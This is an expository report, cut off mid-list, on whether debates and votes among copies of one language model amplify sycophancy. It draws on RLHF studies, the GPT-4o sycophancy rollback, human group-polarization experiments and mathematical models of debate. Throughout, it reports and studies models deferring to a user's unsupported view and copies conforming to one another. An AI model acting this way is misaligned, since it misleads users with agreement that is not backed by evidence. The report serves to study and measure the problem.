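# Do debates among copies of one AI model amplify agreement with the user?

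## What counts as amplified agreement with the user

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes how probable each possible next word, or fragment of a word, is. Software then picks one according to those probabilities, a step called *sampling*, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because sampling is partly random, the same model can answer the same question differently on different runs.

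A *copy* is one running instance of a model. Copies of the same model have identical weights (the numbers set during training) and differ only in their random sampling and in any separate prompt or role a developer gives them. Running more copies takes more computing time but no new training, and it may improve accuracy. If one copy makes a random error, such as misreading a figure, the others will probably not make the same one, so comparing their answers can expose it.

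That reasoning depends on the copies making different mistakes. They all have the same training, and if the prompt includes a user's opinion, they all receive that too. If each copy leans toward the opinion, the group may return it with more votes but no additional evidence.

### Debate, critique and ensemble

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested groups of models on a school arithmetic problem that can illustrate the three usual ways of combining copies. Mark is choosing between two party venues. One charges a flat $200, and food adds $5 a guest. The other charges $25 a guest, food included. The costs are equal at 10 guests, since 200 + 5 × 10 = 25 × 10. Anyone who forgets the $5 for food divides 200 by 25 and gets 8.

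In a *debate*, copies answer, read each other's answers and answer again. The common protocol comes from Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, who ran it with three copies and two rounds. Suppose two copies begin with 10 and the third, having forgotten the food, with 8. Each copy then receives the other two solutions, with an instruction to use them as advice and give an updated answer. The third copy reads about the $5 and changes to 10. After the last round the software takes the majority answer. In the notation of Wynn and colleagues, minus the wording of the prompts, one step for copies of a model $l$ is

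$$g_i^{t} \sim l\big(q,\ \{g_j^{t-1}\}_{j \neq i},\ g_i^{t-1}\big)$$

where $q$ is the question, $g_i^{t}$ is the response of copy $i$ in round $t$, and $\sim$ means that the response is a random draw. Nobody has a side to defend, so "debate" is a slightly grand name for it, and a copy may simply adopt what it reads. Du and colleagues themselves remarked that the copies were "agreeable" and could converge on a wrong answer.

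In *critique*, one copy gives feedback on another's work, but not the reverse. The first copy drafts the answer 8. A second copy, asked to find faults in the draft, replies that the first venue's price leaves out the food. The first copy then revises its answer to 10. The critic sees a single draft and no tally of opinions, so it has no majority to join, but it could still try to please the draft's author.

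The copies in an *ensemble* never see each other's work. If five of them answer 10, 10, 8, 10 and 8, a vote returns 10. The software can instead score the answers with a separate model and return the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. Because the copies exchange nothing, any extra agreement with the user has to come from how the software combines their answers.

### Sycophancy and the training behind it

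*Sycophancy* means agreeing with a view the user has stated when the model would answer differently if nobody had stated one. A model that answers 10 to the question alone, but 8 when the user adds "I think it's eight," appears to have been sycophantic.

Researchers also use "sycophancy" more broadly. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and distinguished deference to a user's positions from flattering or comforting the user as a person. They also surveyed 106 experts, 94% of whom thought sycophancy was a significant problem in current systems, though the experts disagreed considerably about which behaviours count as sycophancy. Copies of a model debate or vote on positions, so the relevant kind here is agreement with the user's positions.

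Language models agree with users partly because of how companies train them to be assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences, and further training shifts the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters like hearing their own opinions back, the reward model learns to score such answers higher. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that responses in existing preference data were more likely to be preferred if they matched the user's views. They also found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

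Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, under light optimisation, training raises agreement with a user's false belief if, among the answers the model would already give, those that agree score higher on average than those that correct the user. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of a set of questions in which a user held a false belief, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had been trained with an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it thought the clicks had probably contributed, along with other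 changes in the same update.

Approval is only part of the cause, though. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from before, during and after this later training. Models trained only to predict text, which no rater had scored, already moved toward an answer that someone asserted in the prompt. The later training added a tendency to drop an answer already given when the user objected.

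### Four things that look alike in a transcript

Suppose the user has said "eight" and all three copies end the debate at 8. Sycophancy could explain this result if each copy would have answered 10 without the user's remark. *Peer conformity*, in which a copy changes its answer to match the others regardless of what the user thinks, could also explain it. To test for conformity, researchers can show a copy the same peer answers with no user's view in the prompt. Wynn and colleagues use "sycophancy" for deference to other models as well as to the user. Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026), in *Too Polite to Disagree*, distinguish the two and measure only agreement with the user.

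A third possibility is that all the copies share a bias. Perhaps the model tends to forget the food and would have said 8 to anybody. The copies then agree with the user, but not because the user influenced them. To guard against this, Kasprova and colleagues first ask the model each question neutrally. In two of their three measures, they then count only the questions on which the model's own answer differed from the user's.

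In the remaining case, three copies say 8, the user points out that Mark must also pay for food, and they change to 10. This change is justified, and a model that never made such changes would be useless. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that a change is justified if the evidence available at the time supports it, whether or not the new answer turns out to be true, because good evidence can point to a wrong answer and an unsupported assertion can happen to be right. On this view, even "I think it's eight" is weak evidence, and the mistake is to give it too much weight. The paper's experiments on four frontier models partly support this. The same false claim swayed the models far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when it came from the user. But the models still gave the user's unsupported word more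 weight than that of a neutral third party.

That last comparison is the basis of a stricter measure. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) elicits a model's probability for an outcome with no opinion in the prompt, with an unnamed third party's opinion, and with the same opinion attributed to the user. The difference between the last two probabilities is the part that depends on who holds the opinion, and *BASIL* calls it the "user effect". This report uses the term more broadly below, for the whole difference between a stated view and none. The broad measure is easier to apply to a group, but it counts justified persuasion along with sycophancy. Most of that confusion goes away if the user asserts something false and gives no reasons.

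The four can also occur together in one debate. For example, one copy might give in to the user, and the other two might then give in to that copy. Their changes look like peer conformity, but they would not have happened if the user had stated no opinion. Amplification, if it exists, may consist largely of this indirect agreement.

### Where the user comes in

The user's view can enter a debate most simply through the opening prompt, where every copy reads it before answering. Debate can repeat this exposure. In the discussions Kasprova and colleagues ran, each new round's prompt restated the user's assertion next to the peers' latest answers.

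A user can also state a view during the debate, after the copies have answered. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) describes several forms of rebuttal, including a full chain of reasoning, an alternative answer with no reasoning, and a simple "Are you sure?" Timing makes a large difference. Yao and colleagues told assistants of 7 to 8 billion parameters "I think the answer is X", where X was a wrong option. Among questions they otherwise got right, the assistants followed the user on 12 to 52% when the sentence came before the question, and on 61 to 100% when it came as a reply to their answer. An experiment that gives the user's view only in the opening prompt may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when a user interrupts.

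Or the user may stay silent until the end and then act as judge, choosing among the answers or rating the outcome. This can favour the user's opinion even if the copies don't know it, because a user who sees both 8 and 10 on the list can pick 8. Knowing that someone will judge the answers might also change them, but Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found little sign of that in single models. The user's false claim influenced a model about equally whether it was told that the user would see its reply or that only a private grader would.

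### The user effect, amplification and two controls

The *user effect* is how much more often a group or a single copy endorses a view when the user states it than when nobody does. *Amplification* is the group's user effect minus the single copy's. For example, suppose there are 100 questions, each with one claim that a user might make, and the endorsements are as follows.

| | Nobody states the claim | The user states the claim | User effect |
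|---|---|---|---|
| Single copy | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Group | 18 | 45 | 27 |

Amplification is 27 − 20 = 7 questions. The group endorses 8 more of these claims than the single copy does even when no user mentions them, so comparing only the figures in the column with the user (45 − 30 = 15) would overstate amplification by 8.

The group's 18 comes from the *no-user control*, in which the group debates the same questions without being given a user's view. A group's answers can shift even then. Human groups often finish a discussion leaning further in the direction they already leaned, which psychologists call group polarization, and voting alone can raise or lower the count. Without this control, an experimenter would mistake all of these shifts for deference to the user.

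The *no-peer control* separates the effect of reading other copies' answers from the effect of answering repeatedly. A copy in a debate does both, perhaps with the user's claim restated at each attempt. In this control, a copy answers as many times as in the debate but sees no other answers. Suppose a lone copy, on its third attempt, endorses 12 of the claims when nobody states them and 39 when the user does. Its user effect is 27, the same as the group's. Users would still see the 7 questions of amplification, but repetition would account for all of them. If the debate ends with a vote, the fair comparison is the same vote taken over copies that each worked alone.

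Both controls are needed, because the lone copy answering three times measures only what hearing the user three times does to a copy by itself, and the group debating without a user measures only how far a group drifts when the user is silent.

Even with both in place, an amplification of 7 on 100 questions should be read with caution. If the four counts in the table were independent, its standard error would be about 8, although it is usually smaller when everyone gets the same questions. The result also depends on the scale. The user's remark multiplies the single copy's odds of endorsing a claim by 3.9 (from 10:90 to 30:70) and the group's by 3.7 (from 18:82 to 45:55), so there is no amplification in odds. Yao and colleagues explain how the two scales can give different results: an answer changes only when the push from the claim exceeds the lead that the model's own answer had. A group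 whose answers start with smaller leads will change more of them under the same push. Counting questions measures how often the user hears agreement, which is the practical worry, but a higher count doesn't necessarily mean that the copies have come to give the user's opinion more weight.

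## Experiments on human discussion groups

In *group polarization*, the members of a group move together, further toward the side they already favoured. The term can mislead because the group does not split into two camps. Copies of a model that have all read the same user's opinion may also start out leaning the same way, so explanations of group polarization in people are a natural source of predictions about copies.

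### From the risky shift to group polarization

In 1961 James Stoner, a master's student at MIT, tested the common belief that groups are more cautious than individuals. Participants read about people choosing between a safe option and a riskier, more attractive one. In one standard case, an engineer with a secure job considers joining a new company that may fail. Each participant wrote down the lowest chance of success at which the engineer should take the new job. Groups then discussed the cases and agreed on a figure for each. The groups usually accepted worse odds than their members had on average beforehand, and researchers named this the "risky shift".

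The name "risky shift" didn't last, because on some cases discussion made people more cautious. In one, a father of two with a low salary and no savings was thinking of selling his life insurance to buy shares. Most people would advise him against it before talking to anyone. As Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) recount in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, Myers and Arenson showed in 1972 that discussion strengthens whichever inclination the members start with. Myers and Lamm reviewed the early evidence in 1976. By 1995, according to Brauer and colleagues, more than 200 studies had found the effect in groups whose members all started with the same inclination.

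Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found in 1969 that group discussion made political attitudes more extreme, using a design that many others copied. Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude (1973) describe the experiment in *Group-Induced Extremization*. French students privately rated statements about their president, Charles de Gaulle, on a scale from −3 to +3. Small groups then discussed each statement until they agreed on one position. Each student then gave another private rating, which showed whether they had only gone along with the group. The average rating was 0.90 before discussion and 1.18 after it. On statements about Americans, whom the students viewed unfavourably, it went from −0.61 to −1.09. The shift persisted in the final private ratings.

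Myers and Bishop, among others, had some participants give their ratings twice without any discussion. Those ratings did not shift, so answering a second time does not seem to explain the change in the discussion groups. But "more extreme" is a strong phrase for a movement of 0.28 or 0.48 on a seven-point scale, and the typical student still had a fairly moderate opinion of de Gaulle after the discussion.

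A group's average opinion can also become more extreme when no member's opinion does. Lamm and colleagues give the example of four people who rate a statement +5, +2, +1 and −2, for an average of 1.5. After the discussion, the fourth person moves to 0 and the others don't move. This raises the average to 2, but lowers the members' average distance from neutral from 2.5 to 2. Lamm and colleagues thought that much of the evidence up to 1973 consisted of such shifts, in which a minority gave in to a majority. They knew of one experiment, by Myers and Bishop, in which individual positions had also become more extreme, and wanted it repeated. When copies of a model vote between two answers, the only change they can show is a minority giving in, because an answer such as 8 has no more extreme version.

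In a later experiment, reported in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) put 63 Colorado citizens into groups they expected to be like-minded from the start. Some groups came from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and others from Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. All of them discussed affirmative action, global warming and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards, the people from Boulder were more liberal on all three issues, and those from Colorado Springs were more conservative. All six shifts went in the expected direction, but they are not independent results, because each city's three shifts came from the same few groups. In the working-paper version, Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie add that the members of each group agreed with one another more after talking. Agreement rose within the groups while the two cities moved apart, which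 is a reason not to take a group's unanimity as a sign that it is right.

### Hearing new arguments

Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur developed the explanation called *persuasive-arguments theory*. In this theory, each issue has a pool of arguments for and against. Each person has thought of only a few of them, and the balance of those few determines the person's opinion. In a discussion, people mostly voice arguments for the side they favour. In an experiment by Myers and Bishop that Lamm and colleagues cite, 76% of the arguments supported the side most participants had initially preferred. Each member therefore hears some new reasons for the view they already held and few against it, and moves further in that direction.

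A little probability makes the role of the *new* arguments clearer. Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks*, treat the strength of an argument $A$ for a claim $C$ as a likelihood ratio: how probable the argument would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false. If the arguments are independent of each other once the truth of the claim is fixed, someone who has heard $n$ of them should have the odds

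$$\frac{P(C \mid A_1,\dots,A_n)}{P(\text{not } C \mid A_1,\dots,A_n)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \prod_{k=1}^{n} \frac{P(A_k \mid C)}{P(A_k \mid \text{not } C)}$$

Suppose three people start with even odds on a claim. Each has thought of three arguments for it, each of which doubles the odds, and one against, which halves them. Each person's odds are then 4 to 1, or 80%. Together they have six different arguments for the claim and two against. If they share everything, each should end at 16 to 1, or 94%. If they share only the arguments in favour, each has heard six for the claim but still knows only one against, which gives 32 to 1, or 97%. But if all three had thought of the same four arguments, they would stay at 80% however long they talked.

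People who pool real evidence should become more confident, so polarization is not necessarily a mistake. In this example, only the rise from 94% to 97% comes from what they left out of the discussion.

To test whether arguments alone can shift opinions, Burnstein and Vinokur gave people new arguments without telling them what the other group members thought. Brauer and colleagues cite two of these studies, from 1973 and 1974, as support for persuasive arguments theory because opinions still shifted. An experiment in *Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization, and Choice Shifts* (1984) varied the number and persuasiveness of the arguments and found that both affected the shift.

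One side may also have better arguments, or ones that are easier to make. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members in total. The juries systematically awarded more than their median juror had favoured before deliberating. The researchers attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry" that favours arguments for higher awards. With such an asymmetry, discussion could move a group toward one side even if its members had not clearly leaned that way.

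### Learning where others stand

*Social-comparison theory* explains the same shift without any exchange of reasons. Suppose that the people in a group admire risk-taking. Each member wants to be somewhat bolder than average and assumes that their own choice already is bolder. During the discussion, they learn that the others are just as bold. Each member then makes a riskier choice to get ahead again, so the whole group shifts toward risk.

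Baron and Roper (1976) and Myers (1978) showed participants other people's positions without any arguments, giving either the average answer or the distribution of answers. Brauer and colleagues report that this was enough to polarize attitudes without any discussion.

However, people's positions can also be evidence, even without their arguments. If several sensible people favour a risky choice, they probably have reasons, and someone who learns of their choice may try to guess those reasons. Two experiments with 122 students, reported in *What Do Differences Between Own, Admired, and Attributed Choices Have to Do With Group Induced Shifts in Choice?*, support this explanation, suggesting that people admire extreme choices because such choices imply that the person has persuasive reasons for them. So if people shift after seeing only others' positions, that doesn't prove they cared about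 their standing in the group.

In *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, Vinokur and Burnstein tested a situation in which the two theories make opposite predictions. They formed groups that contained two similar-sized camps on opposite sides of an issue. If members compare themselves mainly with their own camp, each camp should become more extreme and the gap should widen. If they respond to arguments, the gap should narrow, because they will hear many new ones from the other camp. In two experiments with 455 students, it narrowed greatly. The groups' overall averages also became somewhat more extreme, but this effect was much smaller. The camps converged less on popular discussion topics, as they should if people have already heard most of the arguments on those topics.

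This is good evidence that arguments matter, but weaker evidence that comparison doesn't. In *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, Burnstein and Vinokur maintained that arguments alone are an adequate explanation. They were disagreeing with Sanders and Baron, who held that comparison motivates the shift and arguments only help it along. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis, which combined results from both sides of the dispute, concluded that both processes contribute and that arguments tend to have larger effects. The question isn't entirely settled, and *Meta-analysis*, a recent paper on research methods, uses the cause of group polarization as its example of a theoretical question that still needs an answer.

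Neither theory explains well why some like-minded groups fail to polarize. In *Rhetorically-Induced Group Polarization in Small Opinion Networks*, Gabbay, Kelly and colleagues (2017) had groups of three discuss online how much to bet on whether the favourite in an American football game would win by more than a margin set by bookmakers. All three members of a group were on the same side of the bet. Both theories therefore predict larger bets after discussion on either side, but bets rose significantly on only one.

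Gabbay and colleagues attribute this to how majorities form. The members tended to discuss who would win the game, which is easier to judge than the margin. When a group backs the favourite, the members with medium and large bets then sound nearly alike, since both are sure the favourite will win. These two form a majority, and the cautious third member joins them. If this is right, the outcome depends on how opinions are spread at the start, which the older theories mostly leave out.

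### Repetition and the rules of discussion

Brauer and colleagues suspected that stating one's own view, as people in a discussion often do several times, is enough to make that view more extreme. They put 140 students into 35 groups of four whose members were on the same side of five political issues. The students met in pairs, and each spoke for 30 seconds on an issue the experimenters had assigned. A fixed schedule determined how often each student spoke on an issue (zero to six times) and heard others speak on it (zero to five times). The schedule made the two counts almost uncorrelated, so the researchers could estimate the effect of speaking separately from that of hearing.

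Students became reliably more extreme on the issues they had spoken about more often. People in the earlier controls gave their ratings twice and did not shift, perhaps because marking a questionnaire a second time is a much weaker form of repetition than defending an opinion aloud six times to different people. Speaking more often had a larger effect in groups whose members repeated each other's arguments and built on them. In a second experiment, Brauer and colleagues told some groups to use one another's arguments and others to avoid doing so, and speaking more often had a larger effect in the groups that borrowed arguments.

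That result is also evidence that the rules of a discussion, in this case a rule against echoing, can reduce polarization. Gabbay and colleagues found that three-person groups shifted their bets less when members could communicate only along a chain than when everyone could talk to everyone. The largest reversal came from the choice of members, in groups that Vinokur and Burnstein composed of two opposing camps. None of these changes required better-informed or more open-minded people.

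### What each theory predicts for copies

If new arguments cause polarization, copies of one model should polarize less than people do. Someone in Boulder may have read an article that nobody else in the group has seen, but copies have the same weights and so the same stock of arguments. Unless a developer gives them different documents, they differ mainly in which arguments come up when they sample an answer. Still, an argument can in effect be new to a copy that could have written it but didn't, because it may have little influence on that copy's answer until another copy presents it.

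The theory therefore predicts a modest shift, mostly in the first exchange, when most of the new arguments appear. The shift should be larger if the copies' first answers contain more varied reasons, and smaller on familiar questions, where every copy makes the same points. A single copy that lists as many different arguments as the group would have produced should shift about as far as the group does.

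A user's stated view can change this by affecting which arguments the copies produce. Suppose that without a stated view, each copy writes two arguments for a claim and two against, all equally strong, and that three copies together have four different arguments on each side. A single copy and the group then both give the claim a probability of 50%. If the user endorses the claim without offering any evidence, and each copy now writes three arguments for it and one against, the copies are in the same position as the three people in the earlier example. Each gives the claim 80% alone, and 94% after they pool six arguments for it and two against. The user's view has raised the probability by 30 points for a single copy and 44 for the group, an amplification of 14 points.

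Each copy would mistake the others' arguments for a fair sample of the possible arguments, when the user's remark had biased all three lists in the same direction. If the lists were identical, pooling them would add nothing, and there would be no amplification.

Discussion can also move a group away from the user's view. Human groups move toward the side they already favour, so a group of copies should move toward the user only if most of them agree with the user after reading the remark. In the experiments by Yao and colleagues, assistants gave up a correct answer on at most about half of the questions when they read the user's wrong answer beforehand, but on well over half when the user objected afterwards. If several copies of those assistants debated, polarization would tend to pull them back to the right answer in most cases where the user's answer came first, and further toward the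 user where the objection came afterwards. This is only a rough guide, since those rates are averages over questions and each debate is about one question. Still, debate could appear to reduce sycophancy in one experiment and increase it in another, even with the same model.

Social-comparison theory, taken literally, predicts no shift among copies, because they have no reputation with one another and will not meet again. But they learned to write from texts by people who cared about such things, and later training favoured answers that people liked, so they may behave as if they cared too. To test this, an experimenter could take a copy that rated a proposal 7 out of 10 and show it that its peers also gave the proposal 7. A copy that only conforms would stay at 7, while one that imitates social comparison would move to 8. The copy might also move to 8 because it takes the other ratings as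 independent evidence, so the experimenter should repeat the test after telling it that its peers are copies of itself that read the same prompt. If it was responding to evidence, it should then move less.

People in these experiments could gain standing only with the group, but copies of a model may try to impress the user instead. Copies trained in a way that makes them seek approval might compete to agree with the user, each endorsing the user's opinion a little more warmly than the last. Reading the others' answers would then raise agreement with the user even if those answers contained no new reasons.

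If copies of a model resemble the students in the study by Brauer and colleagues, a copy in the no-peer control should grow more extreme as it restates its answer over several rounds, even though it reads only its own earlier text. Copies that quote each other's arguments should also shift more than copies told not to. The mechanism may well be different. Brauer and colleagues think that people who repeat an opinion focus more and more on whatever fits it, whereas a copy may continue in the same direction just because consistent text is more probable.

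The analogy is weakest for the user's influence, because participants brought their own leanings and no outsider stated an opinion and then waited for the group's answer. The experiments also dealt mostly with attitudes and risks, which often have no correct answer that a member could demonstrate to the others. On an arithmetic problem, a single copy that points out the forgotten cost of the food might convert a majority, but the Colorado discussions had no equivalent. The mock juries may be the closest parallel to a user's influence. If training has made it easier to argue persuasively for the user's opinion than against it, copies that start evenly split could still drift toward that opinion, much as the juries drifted toward higher awards.

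## Mathematical models of votes, debates and selection among copies

The simplest group to analyse is one that votes, because its members exchange nothing. Suppose five copies answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each agrees with the user with probability $p$. The majority agrees with the user if at least three copies do, which has probability

$$f(p) = 10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

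For $p = 0.6$ this is 0.683, and for $p = 0.3$ it is 0.163. A vote exaggerates whichever way each copy already leans.

A vote of five can either amplify or reduce the user's influence. If the user's remark raises $p$ from 0.3 to 0.6, the user effect is 30 points for a single copy and 52 for the vote, an amplification of 22 points. If the remark raises $p$ from 0.1 to 0.3, the vote goes from 0.009 to 0.163, so its user effect is 15 points, compared with 20 for a single copy. The slope of the curve is $30p^2(1-p)^2$, which exceeds 1 only when $p$ is between about 0.24 and 0.76, so the vote amplifies a small push from the user only on questions where the model was fairly undecided.

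An average over many questions can hide these effects. Suppose $p$ is 0.1 on half the questions and 0.6 on the other half. A single copy agrees with the user on 35% of all questions and the group's vote does on 34.6%, so voting seems to have no effect. But the group almost never agrees with the user on the first half, and agrees more than two-thirds of the time on the second.

The calculation also depends on what an agreement rate of 60% means. Each copy might have a 60% chance of agreeing with the user on every question, or all the copies might agree on 60% of the questions and none on the rest. In the second case the copies are perfectly correlated, so the vote also agrees with the user 60% of the time, and the four extra copies use computing time without changing the result. Nearly the same thing happens when developers set the sampling *temperature*, which controls how random the choice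 of each word is, to zero. An experimenter has to sample each question several times to tell the two cases apart.

### When debate leaves the average unchanged

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured what debate adds to a vote, using five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on seven sets of questions ranging from arithmetic to medicine. A single copy averaged 72% correct, a vote over the five copies' first answers reached 77%, and the best debate format reached 74%. The same test with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B gave 62% for a single copy, 72% for the vote and 70% for the best debate format.

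How the software extracts the copies' answers can reverse this ranking. On school mathematics problems, debate scored 75% and voting 67% when the software used the extraction method from earlier debate research. When Choi and colleagues told the copies to write the final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 89% and voting 94%. Some of debate's reputation may come from software that misread correct answers.

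They explain the weak results with a model of debate in which each copy has a weight for every possible answer. The probability that it gives an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. Formally, the copy draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with these weights, then uses those probabilities to draw an answer. After each round, each copy increases each answer's weight by the number of copies, including itself, that gave that answer.

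Suppose each of five copies starts with a weight of 6 on the user's answer and 4 on the alternative, so that it agrees with the user with probability 0.6. On average three of the five agree in the first round. The weights become 9 and 6, and the probability is still 0.6. In any one debate, luck matters. If four copies agree, the probability rises to 10/15, or 0.67, and if only two do, it falls to 8/15, or 0.53. These movements cancel exactly. If $A$ is the total weight, $n$ the number of answers read and $p_t$ the probability after round $t$, then

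$$E[p_{t+1} \mid \text{history}] = \frac{A\,p_t + n\,p_t}{A+n} = p_t$$

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a *martingale*. A gambler's money in a series of fair bets is the usual example.

The theorem applies only when each copy's belief equals the average belief of the copies whose answers it reads, itself included. Identical copies that all read each other meet this condition, and so does a copy that reads only its own answers. Copies in a ring, each reading its two neighbours, may not meet it, because chance differences in what they read can make their beliefs differ.

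To test the theorem, Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of five copies over five rounds and described it as essentially flat. For Qwen, that description fits four of the seven datasets, but on formal logic accuracy fell from 49% to 40%. Flat accuracy is also weak evidence for the theorem, since copies that ignored each other would produce it too. A more direct test held a debate's history fixed, ran the next round five times and compared the average accuracy with the accuracy just before. In six such comparisons on formal logic, the two never differed by more than 2.3 points.

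The model contains no user, but the theorem still holds if the user's answer replaces the correct one. If the user's remark raises each copy's starting probability of giving that answer from 0.3 to 0.6, debate leaves both values unchanged on average, so it does not amplify the 30-point user effect. A majority vote does amplify it, whether taken before or after the debate. With the weights above, the majority agrees with the user with probability 0.683 before the debate and 0.675 after one round.

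Debate makes the copies more alike, because they all read the same answers and shift together in a random direction. After one round, the chance that all five copies give the same answer rises from 8.8% to 10.3%, and it keeps rising with further rounds. The user may therefore see unanimous groups more often, even though debate doesn't make the copies agree with the user more often.

Restating the user's view in every round would change the result. If each copy counts the restatement as one more answer, its expected probability after a round is (6 + 3 + 1)/16, or 0.625. A lone copy that rereads only its own answer and the user's remark reaches (6 + 0.6 + 1)/12, or 0.633. In this example, repetition causes all of the drift, and the other copies' answers slightly reduce it. Without a control in which copies see no peers' answers, researchers would wrongly attribute the drift to debate.

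### What makes the average move

The average doesn't change because right and wrong answers count equally. Anything that gives right answers more weight will raise it. Choi and colleagues showed this by using an answer key to prevent copies from changing a correct answer. In five-round debates on formal logic, accuracy after the final vote rose from 50% to 68%. Real users have no answer key, but on some tasks a proof checker or a program's test suite can serve a similar purpose.

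Without the answer key, they tried letting copies keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority. In two-round debates, this raised average accuracy from 73% to 76%, slightly below that of the plain vote. If the user has already swayed most copies, however, this rule preserves the user's answer.

Confident answers may also carry extra weight. Suppose three copies are right and two are wrong, and the right ones sound more confident, so each right answer counts as 1.2 and each wrong one as 0.7. Adding these to starting weights of 6 and 4 gives 9.6 and 5.4, which raises the probability of the right answer from 0.6 to 0.64. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* that belief in the right answer rises on average from round to round if more confident answers are more often correct.

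Models tend to be overconfident, so Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B to report confidence that matched their accuracy and to use the confidence that others reported. Debates among the trained copies beat a vote among untrained ones in 15 of 16 comparisons, usually by less than two points. Because this training may have improved the copies in other ways, the researchers also trained copies to answer correctly after reading the other copies' answers, with no reward for accurate confidence. These copies beat the vote in only about half of the comparisons, even with more varied starting answers, so training copies to revise well isn't a reliable substitute for training them to report and use confidence.

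The algebra holds whether or not the extra weight goes to the correct answer. If copies sound more confident when they agree with the user, the same calculation moves the group toward the user's opinion. None of these experiments put a user's opinion in the prompt, so we don't know whether the training would still work if the prompt included one. I would want that tested before anyone relied on reported confidence to counter sycophancy.

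Diversity instead changes the answers a debate starts with. Zhu and colleagues sampled ten answers and chose five that included as many distinct answers as possible. The share of debates that began with at least one correct answer rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. The same method could preserve some dissent from the user. If each copy agrees with the user with probability 0.9, five samples include a disagreement 41% of the time and ten samples 65% of the time. But the dissenting answer has no more influence than any other once the debate begins.

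### Counting one opinion several times

In *Debate or Vote* a copy adds up the answers it reads. In the model by Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, it multiplies them. A copy first infers what they call a latent concept $\theta$, which is roughly a way of understanding the question, and then answers accordingly. The probability that it gives answer $z$ to question $x$ after reading responses $z_1, \dots, z_n$ is

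$$P(z \mid x, z_1,\dots,z_n) \propto \sum_{\theta} P(z \mid \theta)\,P(x \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta)$$

The final product represents the influence of the other copies. In the party problem, the question can be read as including the cost of the food at the first venue or as leaving it out. Suppose a copy starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of including the food, and an answer of 8 is three times as probable if the food is left out. After the copy reads one answer of 8, the odds fall to 3 to 1. After two they are even, and after three they are 3 to 1 in favour of leaving the food out.

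That would be reasonable if the three answers were independent. But if all three copies wrote 8 because the user said "I think it's eight", the fourth copy has counted one unsupported remark three times, in addition to reading it directly.

Estornell and Liu proved that as the number of identical copies grows, the chance that another round will change the most probable concept falls to zero. They also proved that as the number of similar answers grows, those answers come to determine the next one, regardless of the question. Their third result is that when some models share a misconception, average accuracy at the end of the debate falls as the number of such models rises. The first two results are limits, so they describe only a tendency in actual debates, which usually have three to ten copies.

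Estornell and Liu tested whether the tendency appears in practice by showing models 11 responses and varying how many gave a randomly chosen answer. The models were more likely to repeat that answer when more of the responses gave it. This is peer conformity, as no user was involved. Passing on only five responses, chosen to be as different as possible, weakened the effect.

They also had a model list the errors in each response, refute them and write a corrected version before the next round. This step uses only prompting, and it helps only if the model finds real errors more often than it invents them. With this step and two ways of filtering the responses, six GPT-3.5 copies answered 79% of a set of school-level questions correctly, compared with 74% in ordinary debate. The main comparisons are with ordinary debate and single copies, so they don't show whether a plain vote would have done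 as well.

If every copy adopts the first round's majority answer, a vote after the debate gives the same result as a vote before it. For example, if five copies each independently agree with the user with probability 0.6, the first-round majority agrees 68.3% of the time. After the debate, each copy also agrees 68.3% of the time, and a final vote doesn't change that rate. But a user who sees the final tally will see five votes to none, even if the first round split three to two.

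### A threshold for conformity

*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) adapts a model that physicists use to explain how the atoms in a magnet line up. In this model, the strength of conformity can vary.

Let a copy's answer be +1 if it agrees with a view and −1 if it doesn't. The average of these answers in round $t$ is $m(t)$, so $m = 1$ means that everyone agrees, $m = 0$ is an even split, and the share that agrees is $(1+m)/2$. Four quantities determine what a copy does next:

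- $z$ is the number of other copies whose answers it reads.
- $\lambda$ is its conformity, the pull that each of those answers exerts.
- $h$ is its own lean toward +1, whatever the others say.
- $T$ is the amount of randomness, for which Okawa uses the sampling temperature.

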